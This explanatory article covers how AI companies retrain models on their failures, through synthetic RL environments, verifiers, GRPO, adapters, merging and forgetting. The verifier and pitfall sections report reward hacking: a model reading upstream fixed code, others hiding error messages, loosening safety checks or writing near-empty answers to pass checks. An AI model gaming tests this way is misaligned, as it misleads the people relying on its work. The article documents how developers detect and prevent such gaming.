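Atreja and colleagues built AdaptFT-Bench to test the agent on messier logs. They took seven combinations of model and public test, altered the questions and recorded the models' answers. Some alterations, such as typos, leave the correct answer unchanged. Others are poison, as in a maths problem where "bought" becomes "didn't buy" but the stored answer still assumes a purchase. Training on that example would teach the model something false. The logs arrive in three stages of roughly 500 each, with poison rates of 15%, 25% and 40%.

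The agent removes training data it judges to be poison and gets up to two attempts per stage. If neither improves the score, it keeps the previous version of the model. Atreja and colleagues compare the agent with simple retraining, which trains once per stage on all the data and releases the result regardless of its score. Simple retraining also learns from wrong corrections and from some of the model's own uncorrected mistakes.

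| Test and model | Agent: clean start → best | Simple retraining: clean start → end |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.9 → 81.2 | 71.6 → 64.7 |
| School maths, Llama 3.2-3B | 27.8 → 34.8 | 19.8 → 14.5 |
| Science questions, Llama 3.2-3B | 74.2 → 78.4 | 52.9 → 55.8 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2-3B | 73.5 → 76.1 | 34.0 → 33.1 |
| Python functions, Qwen3-8B | 89.0 → 90.3 | 74.4 → 72.5 |
| News summaries, Qwen3-8B | 38.9 → 43.1 | 10.9 → 6.5 |
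| Dialogue summaries, Qwen3-8B | 35.6 → 41.4 | 21.7 → 16.8 |

The first five rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give a score for overlap with a reference summary. The agent's score cannot fall because the agent keeps the old version whenever a new one is worse. Simple retraining has no such protection. According to the paper's abstract, simple retraining degrades by up to 43 points, but that is the final gap between the two methods on trivia, and 39.5 points of it existed before any poisoned logs arrived. Simple retraining lost less than one point on trivia and improved on science questions.

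A more controlled comparison on 572 maths questions gave every method perfect corrections. The agent's model scored 72.2%, against 64.4% for simple retraining, so careful selection of examples helped. But a model that trained only on clean questions, and never saw the logs, scored 71.2%. The one-point difference is about six questions, which is well within chance. On the noisy questions, which were the reason for learning from logs, this model did slightly better than the agent's, with 62.6% against 61.7%.

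The artificial logs may also have made diagnosis too easy. A sample query in the paper sorts failures by a field that records which alterations the benchmark's software applied. Real logs have no such field, so if the agent used it in the scored runs, it had less sorting to do than it would in deployment.

A larger limitation is that Pioneer Agent depends on someone else to detect the failures and supply corrections. Most of its tests have an answer key, which a general assistant lacks for most requests. Without one, the agent would have to work from flags like those in the earlier example, where 95% of the first detector's flags were false alarms. Correcting those answers could teach the model to change things it was already doing well.

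## Turning failures into reinforcement learning tasks

To train a model on a failure cluster with reinforcement learning, a company has to turn the cluster into environments, which are tasks the model can attempt repeatedly, each with a starting state, tools and a scoring rule. Building environments used to take a lot of manual work, but AI agents now do much of it.

Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to correct the rounding on invoices. The project contains `billing/invoice.py`, which the program uses, and a nearly identical abandoned copy in a folder called `old`. The agent finds the abandoned copy first, fixes the rounding there and reports success, so the invoices stay wrong. Training the model to imitate a corrected transcript of that session would mostly teach it about one company's files. The model needs to learn to check which code runs, and that takes practice in many different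 projects.

### From one failure to a family of tasks

The pipeline first restores the project's files as they were before the agent's edit, along with the other software they depend on, the customer's request and the agent's tools. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1, uses a team of AI agents for this. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use the newest model in their daily work and can choose to send back their sessions. The coding pipeline keeps sessions that were very complex or went badly. One agent checks that the project can run in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and that software can check the results. It then picks a point to restart from and plans several possible tasks. Another agent sets up the container, the instructions and the tests, and deletes anything that gives away the solution. Several more agents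 attempt the task, an inspector reviews their attempts for errors and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds.

Office tasks often involve live systems, such as a customer database, that nobody would let a model practise on. For these tasks, DeepSeek's pipeline creates mock tools that accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output as the real ones.

One rebuilt session isn't enough, because the model could pass by learning to avoid folders called `old`. The pipeline should vary the names, the programming language, the type of request and the number of misleading files, and in some tasks the file in `old` should be the right one. In *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh et al., 2026), an AI agent writes a program that generates such variations. Each random number fed into the program produces a different task, with its own customers, records and requests.

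The more broadly the pipeline describes a failure, the more it should vary the tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that computes a total but never saves the required report. The description "stops after computing without delivering the required file" also covers similar errors in database and spreadsheet work. Similarly, "edits a copy that nothing uses" would cover a spreadsheet with two versions of a budget as well as the invoice code.

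Faults in the agent's environment can vary too. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logged 177,700 tool responses while agents worked through nine public benchmarks, and sorted the 24,510 errors it found into eight families. It then inserted similar errors at random into training tasks so that the model could practise recovering from them.

### Writing a verifier

It's better to grade the invoice task by running the program, producing some invoices and comparing the totals than by checking whether the agent edited `billing/invoice.py`. A model could pass the file check by adding a blank line, and would fail it after correctly fixing a shared rounding function somewhere else. Coding tasks usually combine two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed it. Pass-to-pass tests should pass both before and after the agent's changes, so they can catch damage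 to code that already worked.

A verifier *R* should at least meet the condition that *UI-Mate* (2026) sets for its tasks:

R(starting state) = 0 and R(finished state) = 1

where the finished state comes from a reference solution. This catches tests that an agent could pass by doing nothing, and tests that even the reference fails. It doesn't catch a verifier that recognises only the reference and rejects every other good solution.

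To check its tasks, the phone maker Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each one four times, as described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). An auditing agent then reads the attempts, judges which ones solved the problem and compares its verdicts with the test scores. If a wrong solution passed, the tests are probably too lax. If a right one failed, they may be too strict, or the software may have crashed. Where a reference solution exists, Xiaomi also runs the tests eight times and screens out tasks whose results change.

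Many machine-generated tasks are broken. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) started with 914 generated tasks in machine learning research, and only 555 (60.7%) passed verification. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that a large share of failures on unverified synthetic websites were caused by the websites themselves, so the model is penalized for failures it couldn't have avoided. For this reason, the grading system in *WebHarbor* (2026) has a separate label for defects that make a task impossible.

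The environment must also keep the answer hidden from the model. When Xiaomi's model was asked to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, it installed a newer release and read the fixed code. In the invoice task, the project's later history might contain the developer's own fix. Xiaomi deletes later history and leftover build files and cuts off network access. It then has a "hack agent" look for loopholes, closes any that the agent finds, and repeats this until the agent finds none. *CodeMidas* (2026) also keeps the verifier out of the environment until the model has finished.

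Even so, Xiaomi's model found some shortcuts during training. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts, and the grader set the reward for those attempts to zero. In a batch of 25,000 attempts, 2% would still be 500, and the figure excludes any undetected cheating.

### GRPO and the choice of difficulty

A common training method for such tasks is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, and the attempts differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. GRPO then compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

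A = (r − r̄) / (s + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, *s* is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage *A* determines how strongly training makes the words in that attempt more or less likely. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A cap keeps any one update from changing the model too much.

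If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model passes a task with probability *p*, the chance of this is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Pass rate | Groups that teach nothing | Average attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 30% | 5.8% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 2% | 85% | 54 |
| 1% | 92% | 104 |

The same figures apply to easy tasks, so a pass rate of 98% wastes as many groups as one of 2%. Larger groups help somewhat. With 16 attempts, the number Xiaomi uses, 72% of groups would be useless at a pass rate of 2%.

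A single failed session is therefore weak evidence of whether a task is suitable. The company has to rerun the rebuilt task to find out whether the model nearly always edits the wrong file or was unlucky once. Kang and colleagues tell their task-writing agent to aim for a pass rate of roughly 30% to 60%. They also recommend partial credit, so that attempts in a group that would otherwise all fail can receive different scores. For some tasks that the model usually passes, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by scores for the quality of the code and the working method, so that better solutions get a higher reward.

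Pass rates change as the model learns. The investment firm Amplify Partners reports that the developers of Kimi K1.5, a Chinese model from 2025, tracked the success rate on each problem and concentrated on those with low rates. It also reports that Foster and colleagues favoured problems with the most variable results and reached their final accuracy in about a third of the training steps.

AI agents can also adjust the difficulty and variety of tasks. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) chooses whether to make each task harder, easier or more varied for the current model. But agents can make tasks too hard. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), a system elaborated its tasks over 15 rounds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the first round's tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 2.5% of the last round's.

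A good pass rate doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that a task-writing model rewarded whenever another model succeeded half the time could simply ask that model to guess a coin flip. The task would look almost ideal by the formula above.

If the model always edits the wrong file, the pipeline can start with an easier version of the task, perhaps with a note explaining how the program starts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more direct method. Software inserts a hint at the point where the model went wrong and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it had with the hint. In the invoice task, the hint could be that nothing imports the file in `old`. The method also helps with a weakness of GRPO, which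 gives every word in an attempt the same advantage and so rewards the mistakes in a successful attempt.

Before training, the company should hold back whole types of tasks for testing, such as every task in one programming language, along with the customer's original session. Success on a random sample from the same generator would show only that the model had learned the generator's patterns. Xiaomi did something similar with harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In three that it kept out of training, the average success rate on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from about 50% to 66%.

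### EvoEnv

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang et al., 2026) describes EvoEnv, a system in which a small model writes its own practice environments and also solves them. Each environment is a short program that generates puzzles, words the questions and scores the answers. In one kind of puzzle, the model must find numbers in a list, such as 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13, that add up to a target, such as 21. A long puzzle of this kind may be hard for a model to solve, but a program that checks the sum is easy to write.

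A new environment has to pass four checks before the model trains on it:

1. It works. The program runs, gives the same puzzle for the same random number, produces varied puzzles, accepts its own reference answer and rejects corrupted ones.
2. It matches its description. The model reviews the code three times, and one rejection is enough to exclude it.
3. The difficulty is suitable. The model tries eight puzzles and must get at least one right and one wrong. The reward for writing an environment is highest at a pass rate of 30%.
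4. It is new. Software compares its wording and code with those of earlier environments.

The reviews in the second check don't affect the reward the model gets for writing environments, so training doesn't push it to write code that merely looks right to the reviewer.

EvoEnv started from ten seed environments and added 840 more in 100 training steps with one of the models. Shi and colleagues used eight tests of mathematics, science and programming to compare it with other kinds of training.

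| Average score after training on | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| A fixed set of maths questions | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| A fixed set of hand-made environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| The model's own questions, marked by its own answers | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

Shi and colleagues argue that fixed training sets become too easy or stop suiting the model. As EvoEnv's tasks became harder, the Instruct model's average score in training fell from 0.88 to 0.61, while its accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. A model trained on a fixed set stayed near 72%. Both difficulty and variety seem to matter. Removing the reward for valid, suitably difficult environments cut the Thinking model's gain from 2.4 points to 0.5, and removing the reward for novelty cut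 it to 0.6.

The gains are modest. The Thinking model scored ten points higher after training with EvoEnv than after training on the fixed maths questions, but 7.6 of those points came from the fixed questions lowering its score. One of the larger improvements, from 65.2% to 70.2% on a science test called GPQA Diamond, is about ten more correct answers in a single run. EvoEnv also doesn't draw on users' failures. It writes whatever puzzles a program can score, and 68% of them involve number theory.

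### Measured gains from training on failures

Kang and colleagues tested the whole process from failure to retrained model. An AI agent compares a model's successful and failed runs to look for missing skills. It keeps a skill if it is missing in at least 10% of failed runs and if its absence is at least 20 percentage points more common in failed runs than in successful ones. The comparison filters out habits that look bad but make little difference to the outcome.

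In simulated customer service, one missing skill was checking the rules before acting. The model had cancelled a cheap flight against the airline's policy. Another missing skill was finishing requests with several parts. When a customer asked to cancel two bookings and change a third, the model cancelled one and started saying goodbye.

Training on environments for four such skills raised the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, from 32.9% to 48.2% on τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark. Training directly on the benchmark's tasks with the same budget raised it to 37.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the same approach raised the model's score from 26% to 41%. The software result is more convincing because the failures came from a separate collection of tasks, whereas the customer service failures came from the benchmark itself. Part of the customer service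 gain also came from how Kang and colleagues combined separately trained skills. Training one adapter, a small set of added weights, on all the environments together gave a score of 40.9%.

A stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, improved less on SWE-bench Verified, from 68% to 73.2%, but it had fewer failures to fix. Training removed 16% of them, compared with 20% of the weaker model's, so the method worked nearly as well.

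All of these failures came from benchmarks that mark every run right or wrong. DeepSeek does use failures from real work, including complaints from its own employees. It attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments, but these also include tasks built from public code, so this doesn't show how much the failures contributed. *ClawLoop* (2026) and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also use failed runs to decide which tasks to create next.

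*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) provides more evidence that machine-made tasks work in general. It sampled 50 of them and found that the model used to create them solved only 12%, while the best rival solved 62%, so a model can write useful tasks that it can't yet do. Reinforcement learning on such tasks alone also improved results on three outside benchmarks.

Companies now use these tasks in large numbers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 120,000 coding tasks, 30,000 of them with synthetic instructions, and 150,000 web search tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. The larger MiMo-V2.6 model's DeepSWE score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during $2.6 million of reinforcement learning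 on a mix of synthetic tasks and tasks based on real code.

### Will better environments speed up AI progress?

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that better environments are unlikely to cause a sudden jump in ability, even if poor ones have been holding models back. Companies were already improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, which probably caused a substantial part of the progress in that period. The existing trend therefore already includes such improvements, and progress would slow without new ones. Any extra work companies now put into environments will come from other projects that were nearly as valuable.

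The essay addresses the objection that AI will soon be able to build good environments itself, which could set off a loop of accelerating improvement. According to the essay, such a loop is possible but would probably start gradually, since AI will help people build mediocre environments well before it can build excellent ones alone. The essay's rough guess was that AI would need to complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which might take three years.

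The 2026 results favour the objection on timing. About a year after the essay, DeepSeek's agents were turning work sessions and public code into training tasks in bulk, and other agents were checking and repairing those tasks. But people still designed that pipeline, and DeepSeek says its model is far from perfect at constructing tasks. The essay's question was when AI could build whole new kinds of good environment from a few suggestions, which is harder than producing more tasks of a kind people have already worked out.

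Redwood seems to have been right that the change would be gradual. In EvoEnv, the share of environments that passed full validation rose from 42% to 63% over 100 steps, with no sudden jump. DeepSeek also trains its model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness, so this ability should keep improving.

The results are weaker evidence about the main argument. Redwood guessed that environments would matter a great deal but probably wouldn't be the most important factor in AI progress. DeepSeek's account suggests that they can be, at least within post-training. But all of a company's gains could come from environments while it still improved at the usual rate. To refute Redwood, someone would have to show that better environments sped up progress.

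Automation could shorten the retraining cycle in either case. If agents cut the building stage in the earlier example from five days to one, the cycle would fall from 22 days to 18, even if the overall trend in AI stayed the same. The writer Vladimir Nesov's claim that automated RLVR could substitute for continual learning also depends on this step.

### How training tasks mislead

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. About 5% of the rewarded attempts are wrong if the model solves the task half the time, but 71% are wrong if it solves the task only 2% of the time. Random errors mainly slow learning down, but if the verifier always misses the same fault, the model can learn to exploit it.

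Machine-made verifiers still make a fair number of errors. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), they agreed with human judges on 84% of 400 runs, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over four rounds. Many disagreements arose because the verifier couldn't see everything that had changed in an application. *VerifierBench* (2026) offers a way to measure such errors before training by running each new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions that its author hasn't seen.

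Work can also pass every test and still be bad. Xiaomi found that models trained mainly on test results increasingly hid error messages and loosened safety checks in the code to pass. A grader that compared passing solutions and favoured the cleaner ones led to smaller, more precise changes. Cursor also caught its model working around synthetic tasks. For agents that use a computer, *Fara-1.5* (2026) adds checks for wasted steps and for made-up personal details, such as an email address the user never gave.

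Some tasks are narrower than the failure they came from. Kang and colleagues trained a model on the customer service skills and then tested it on 129 scenarios from another benchmark, ToolSandBox. Its average score rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but the number of scenarios it completed perfectly rose only from 19 to 20. A model trained on failures from ToolSandBox itself averaged 0.55 and completed 26 scenarios perfectly. Similarly, a company that fixed the invoice problem could find that its model still edits the wrong version of a budget.

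Simulated users cause a different problem, because they may step in more or less often than real users would. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilds real coding sessions with a model playing the user. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user stays silent by default but can offer a correction or make a new request. This default is sensible because the users in Potts and Sudhof's study rarely complained about failures. If a simulated user pointed out every mistake, a model could learn to rely on corrections that real users rarely make. Simulated users can also be too passive. In the customer service case with three bookings, the model and the simulated customer got stuck in a loop after the early goodbye until time ran out, whereas a real customer would probably have repeated the request.

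The hardest failures to train on are those that can't be checked easily. A company can have a model grade the work against a rubric, a list of specific requirements, but *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that checking realistic, open-ended work is itself difficult. For website design, Xiaomi first uses a rubric to check that the page works and follows the request, then has a grader compare several designs and pick the best and worst. This works because the grader can see the finished page, whereas a grader reading a contract can't see whether it will hold up in a later dispute. Unless companies correct for this, automated retraining will fix coding errors much faster than bad legal advice, even when the advice does more harm.

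## Choosing what to change: full retraining, adapters, merging or patches

Once a company has practice tasks for the invoice failure, it has to decide which part of the system to change. It could retrain all of the model's weights, train a small set of added weights, or leave the weights unchanged and add a warning about abandoned folders to the model's instructions. These options differ in cost, speed, how much they affect the model's other behavior, and how easily staff can undo them. The times below are rough and depend on the size of the model.

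| Update | Cost and time | What it can teach | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | Months, on trillions of tokens | Broad knowledge | Keep serving the old model |
| New post-training run from the same base | Days to weeks, and longer as material accumulates | Skills, habits and style | Remove the bad material and run it again |
| Further training of the released checkpoint | Hours to days | Skills, habits and style, one batch at a time | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lose all later updates |
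| Adapter | Hours, on fewer chips | Habits and narrow skills | Unload it |
| Merge | Minutes, plus testing | Nothing new, but it combines what separate runs learned | Merge again without the unwanted part |
| Edit to a single fact | Seconds to minutes | One fact | Restore the saved weights |
| Prompt or written memory | Seconds, plus some context on every request | Whatever fits in the context | Delete the text |

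A company that retrains frequently has to choose between starting again from the base model and continuing from the released checkpoint. Suppose each day's failures need an hour of training. After 100 days, continuing takes one hour, while a run from the base takes 100 hours unless the company drops old material or uses more chips. But the continued model keeps any damage from the 100 updates. If staff discover that the update on day 40 was bad, reverting to the day 39 checkpoint also removes the 60 updates after it.

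### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix *W*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual kind of adapter, freezes *W* and trains two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. Their product is as large as *W*, so the adapter can change every number in it, but only in combinations of 16 basic patterns. A higher rank allows more patterns.

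LoRA mainly saves memory. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, because it stores several extra numbers for every weight it trains. LoRA needs only slightly more chips than running the model. LoRA saves less computation, because the training software still has to run the whole model forwards and pass error signals back through it. For a matrix with *N* rows and columns and an adapter of rank *R*, full fine-tuning takes 3*N*² multiplications per token and LoRA takes 2*N*² + 6*NR*. In the example above, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

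Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning when the models imitated small or medium-sized sets of examples. It did worse when the dataset was too large for the adapter, when the adapters covered only the model's attention layers, which hold a minority of its weights, and in some runs that processed many examples per step.

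In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines Lab explains this by counting information. A model learns something from every token of an example it imitates, but the reward for an attempt shows only whether it succeeded, which is about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million weights, far more than it needs to store that much information. By the same argument, a small adapter could have stored everything DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its 5.3 million training attempts. The argument applies less well to methods that give feedback on each word, such as Cursor's inserted hints, so these may need larger adapters.

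### Where adapters fall short

Later results are less favourable. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems with GRPO. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128. Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of updates, though larger batches did not prevent the collapse in their setup. Two adapter designs that restrict the update in other ways stayed stable, and one reached 84%. Both studies found that very small adapters can learn from this kind of reinforcement learning, so a company has little reason to risk a high rank.

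Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) report results in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that are a bigger problem for LoRA. They trained small models to imitate conversations that follow a branching procedure, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim. An AI judge then scored 200 new conversations per model from 1 to 5.

| Task success | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
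|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Video-call support (14 steps) | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The travel models with adapters finished at least 95% of their conversations, but often skipped decisions or left out required information. A second judge gave them higher scores but ranked the methods in the same order.

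Dennis and colleagues explain the gap by examining how full fine-tuning changed the weights. The best possible rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the change, measured by the sum of the squared weight changes. I find this less convincing than the scores, because full fine-tuning may spread its changes more widely than the task requires. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found full-rank changes after every training method they tried, including reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines managed reinforcement learning with rank-1 adapters.

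The two studies of imitation also measured different things. Thinking Machines compared models by loss, which is lower when a model better predicts the words of the examples. In the travel task, the LoRA model had a lower loss than the fully trained one on unseen conversations (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure much worse. A pipeline that chose between them by loss would therefore release the model that was worse at following the procedure.

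Smaller gaps also appear on ordinary tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. It also cites a test on Llama 2 where even rank 256 did not close the gap in continued pretraining, the usual way to teach a model a new field.

### Merging separately trained models

Suppose one team trains the model to find the right invoice code while another improves its spreadsheets. If both teams start from the same checkpoint, they can work in parallel and merge the results. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe the simplest method, task arithmetic. It subtracts the starting weights *W*₀ from each trained model's weights *W*ᵢ to get a "task vector", then adds the task vectors to the starting weights:

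Δᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

W_merged = W₀ + λ(α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …)

Each α sets how much one model contributes, and λ scales the total. Merging works because models trained briefly from the same checkpoint usually stay close enough that interpolating between their weights also gives a working model. Models from separate pretraining runs may encode the same ability in different places, so adding their weights without first aligning them would produce nonsense.

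Task vectors interfere when two skills need the same weight to move in opposite directions. Say the invoice training raises a weight by 0.40 and the spreadsheet training lowers it by 0.30. The sum is a rise of 0.10, which may suit neither skill. A method called TIES tries to reduce such conflicts in three steps:

1. It trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes in each layer.
2. For each weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change, which here is up.
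3. It combines only the changes that agree with that direction.

TIES therefore keeps the rise of 0.40, which the invoice skill needs, and discards the fall of 0.30. Discarding the fall removes a change that the spreadsheet skill needs, so the method mainly helps when the discarded changes are unimportant.

Hitit and colleagues tested six merging methods on public models, using 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four base models. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and the individual versions, usually by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model, partly because the researchers scaled its changes down to a tenth. The versions also came from developers with unrelated aims. A company that plans its merges can do better, as Cohere did with its 111-billion-weight model. *Command A* (2025) reports that the merged model scored on average only 1.8% below the specialist models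 it combined, although coding suffered more than other skills.

Merging can also repair some of the damage from training. In *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025), models trained on medical text became worse at following instructions and handling long documents. Merging them with the original model, in proportions of 10% to 50%, reduced both problems. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) keeps the trained specialists as separate parts of one larger model instead of adding their weights together, and trains a small router to choose among them.

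### A merged model in production

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe a merged model that the Russian company T-Tech runs for more than 200 internal applications. They analysed failures in production and chose to improve how well the model followed instructions, called tools and handled the company's usual mix of requests. After a shared round of imitation learning, they trained a specialist model in each area with GRPO.

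Each specialist model learned to exploit its reward in a different way. The instruction-following model wrote nearly empty answers that passed the formal checks, the tool-use model called a tool whenever it was uncertain, and the general model wrote long answers. Training them separately let the team fix each problem without disrupting the other two rewards.

| Score | After imitation | Specialist in that area | Merged model | One model trained on all three |
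|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company requests | 66.0 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| Following instructions | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Tool calls in Russian | 58.2 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 60.9 |
| Tool calls in English | 68.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

The merged model kept about 90% of the specialist's gain on Russian tool calls, but only 30% of the gain on instructions. This matters because errors in instructions and formatting made up 37.9% of the failures T-Tech had set out to fix. Joint training did even worse on instructions, but it roughly matched the merge when Tsymboi and colleagues started it from the general specialist and gave it 1.7 times the training budget. The merge's main advantage was therefore that it needed less training. A team can also add a fourth skill by training one more specialist and merging again.

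The order of merging mattered because T-Tech's method, SLERP, combines two models at a time along a curved path between their weights. Merging the instruction and tool specialists first gave a score of 69.0 on company requests, while adding the tool specialist last gave 65.1. The team found the best order by trying all three orders.

The final model handles 116 million requests a month, half of the platform's traffic. It matches or beats a model about seven times its size on T-Tech's main tests and costs 2.8 to 3.9 times less per token. A few teams went back to larger models because they needed stronger agents.

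### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A company that repeatedly updates the same weights risks catastrophic forgetting, and the training method greatly affects that risk. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, by either reinforcement learning or imitation, with dozens of settings for each method. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation lost much more.

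The difference comes from how far training moves the model from its old behaviour. Suppose a model answers a kind of question correctly in style A 60% of the time, correctly in style B 30% of the time, and wrongly the other 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards both styles, and might change the shares to 66%, 33% and 1%. Imitating examples that are all in style B might change them to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both models are now right 99% of the time, but the second has abandoned its usual way of answering. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of such a shift:

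KL = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where *p*(*y*) is the old probability of an answer and *q*(*y*) the new one. It comes to 0.14 for the first model and 2.33 for the second.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-sorting network and 71% in language models. Training only on the model's own correct answers protected old abilities about as well as GRPO. The small network forgot even less with imitation than with reinforcement learning when the imitation examples were as close as possible to its existing behaviour. The protection therefore comes from training on answers the model would plausibly give anyway, and imitation can use such answers too.

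In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They also found a compromise that takes little compute. Imitation caused much less forgetting if the current model wrote fresh examples before each pass through the training data, but examples written once by the initial model were not enough.

A model can learn from its own attempts even when the lesson comes from a person's demonstration. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the demonstration to guide those attempts, much as Cursor uses its hints. One model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a related method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO when trained on programming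 tasks.

But models trained with reinforcement learning still forget. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had used tests too familiar to the models. They trained an image-reading model on five newer tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts.

| Method | Average score just after learning each task | Average score after all five |
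|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7 | 67.3 |

GRPO lost about half as many points as imitation, but 11 points over five updates is still a lot for a company that wants to update every day. Luo and colleagues argue that a small shift on the new task is a poor guide to losses on old tasks that are very different from it. Their method penalises later changes to the weights that moved most during each task, which cut the loss to 2.4 points. A company could also mix old tasks into each update, which this experiment did not do.

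*TSRL* (2026) warns that in the usual recipe of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, the imitation phase can cause forgetting that the later phase does not fully reverse. Damage can also build up with adapters if the company permanently adds each one to the shared weights. Each adapter limits the rank of its own update, but a hundred adapters of rank 16 can together make a change of rank 1,600.

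### Editing single facts

Model editing changes a few weights to replace one fact. One example in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is an edit that teaches a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Researchers had reported success rates of about 96% for such edits. When Yang and colleagues asked the edited models questions in the normal way, the rate fell to 38.5%.

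The older tests gave the models too much help. They supplied the correct preceding words at each step of the answer, so a model that would have begun with the wrong first name still saw "Horacio" before it had to produce "Coppola". They also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hid any later errors.

Repeated edits were less reliable, with only about 10% succeeding after 1,000 in sequence. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most methods could make only dozens of edits before the model's general abilities suffered. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this decline to edits gradually disrupting the few dominant patterns in the weight matrices that those abilities depend on.

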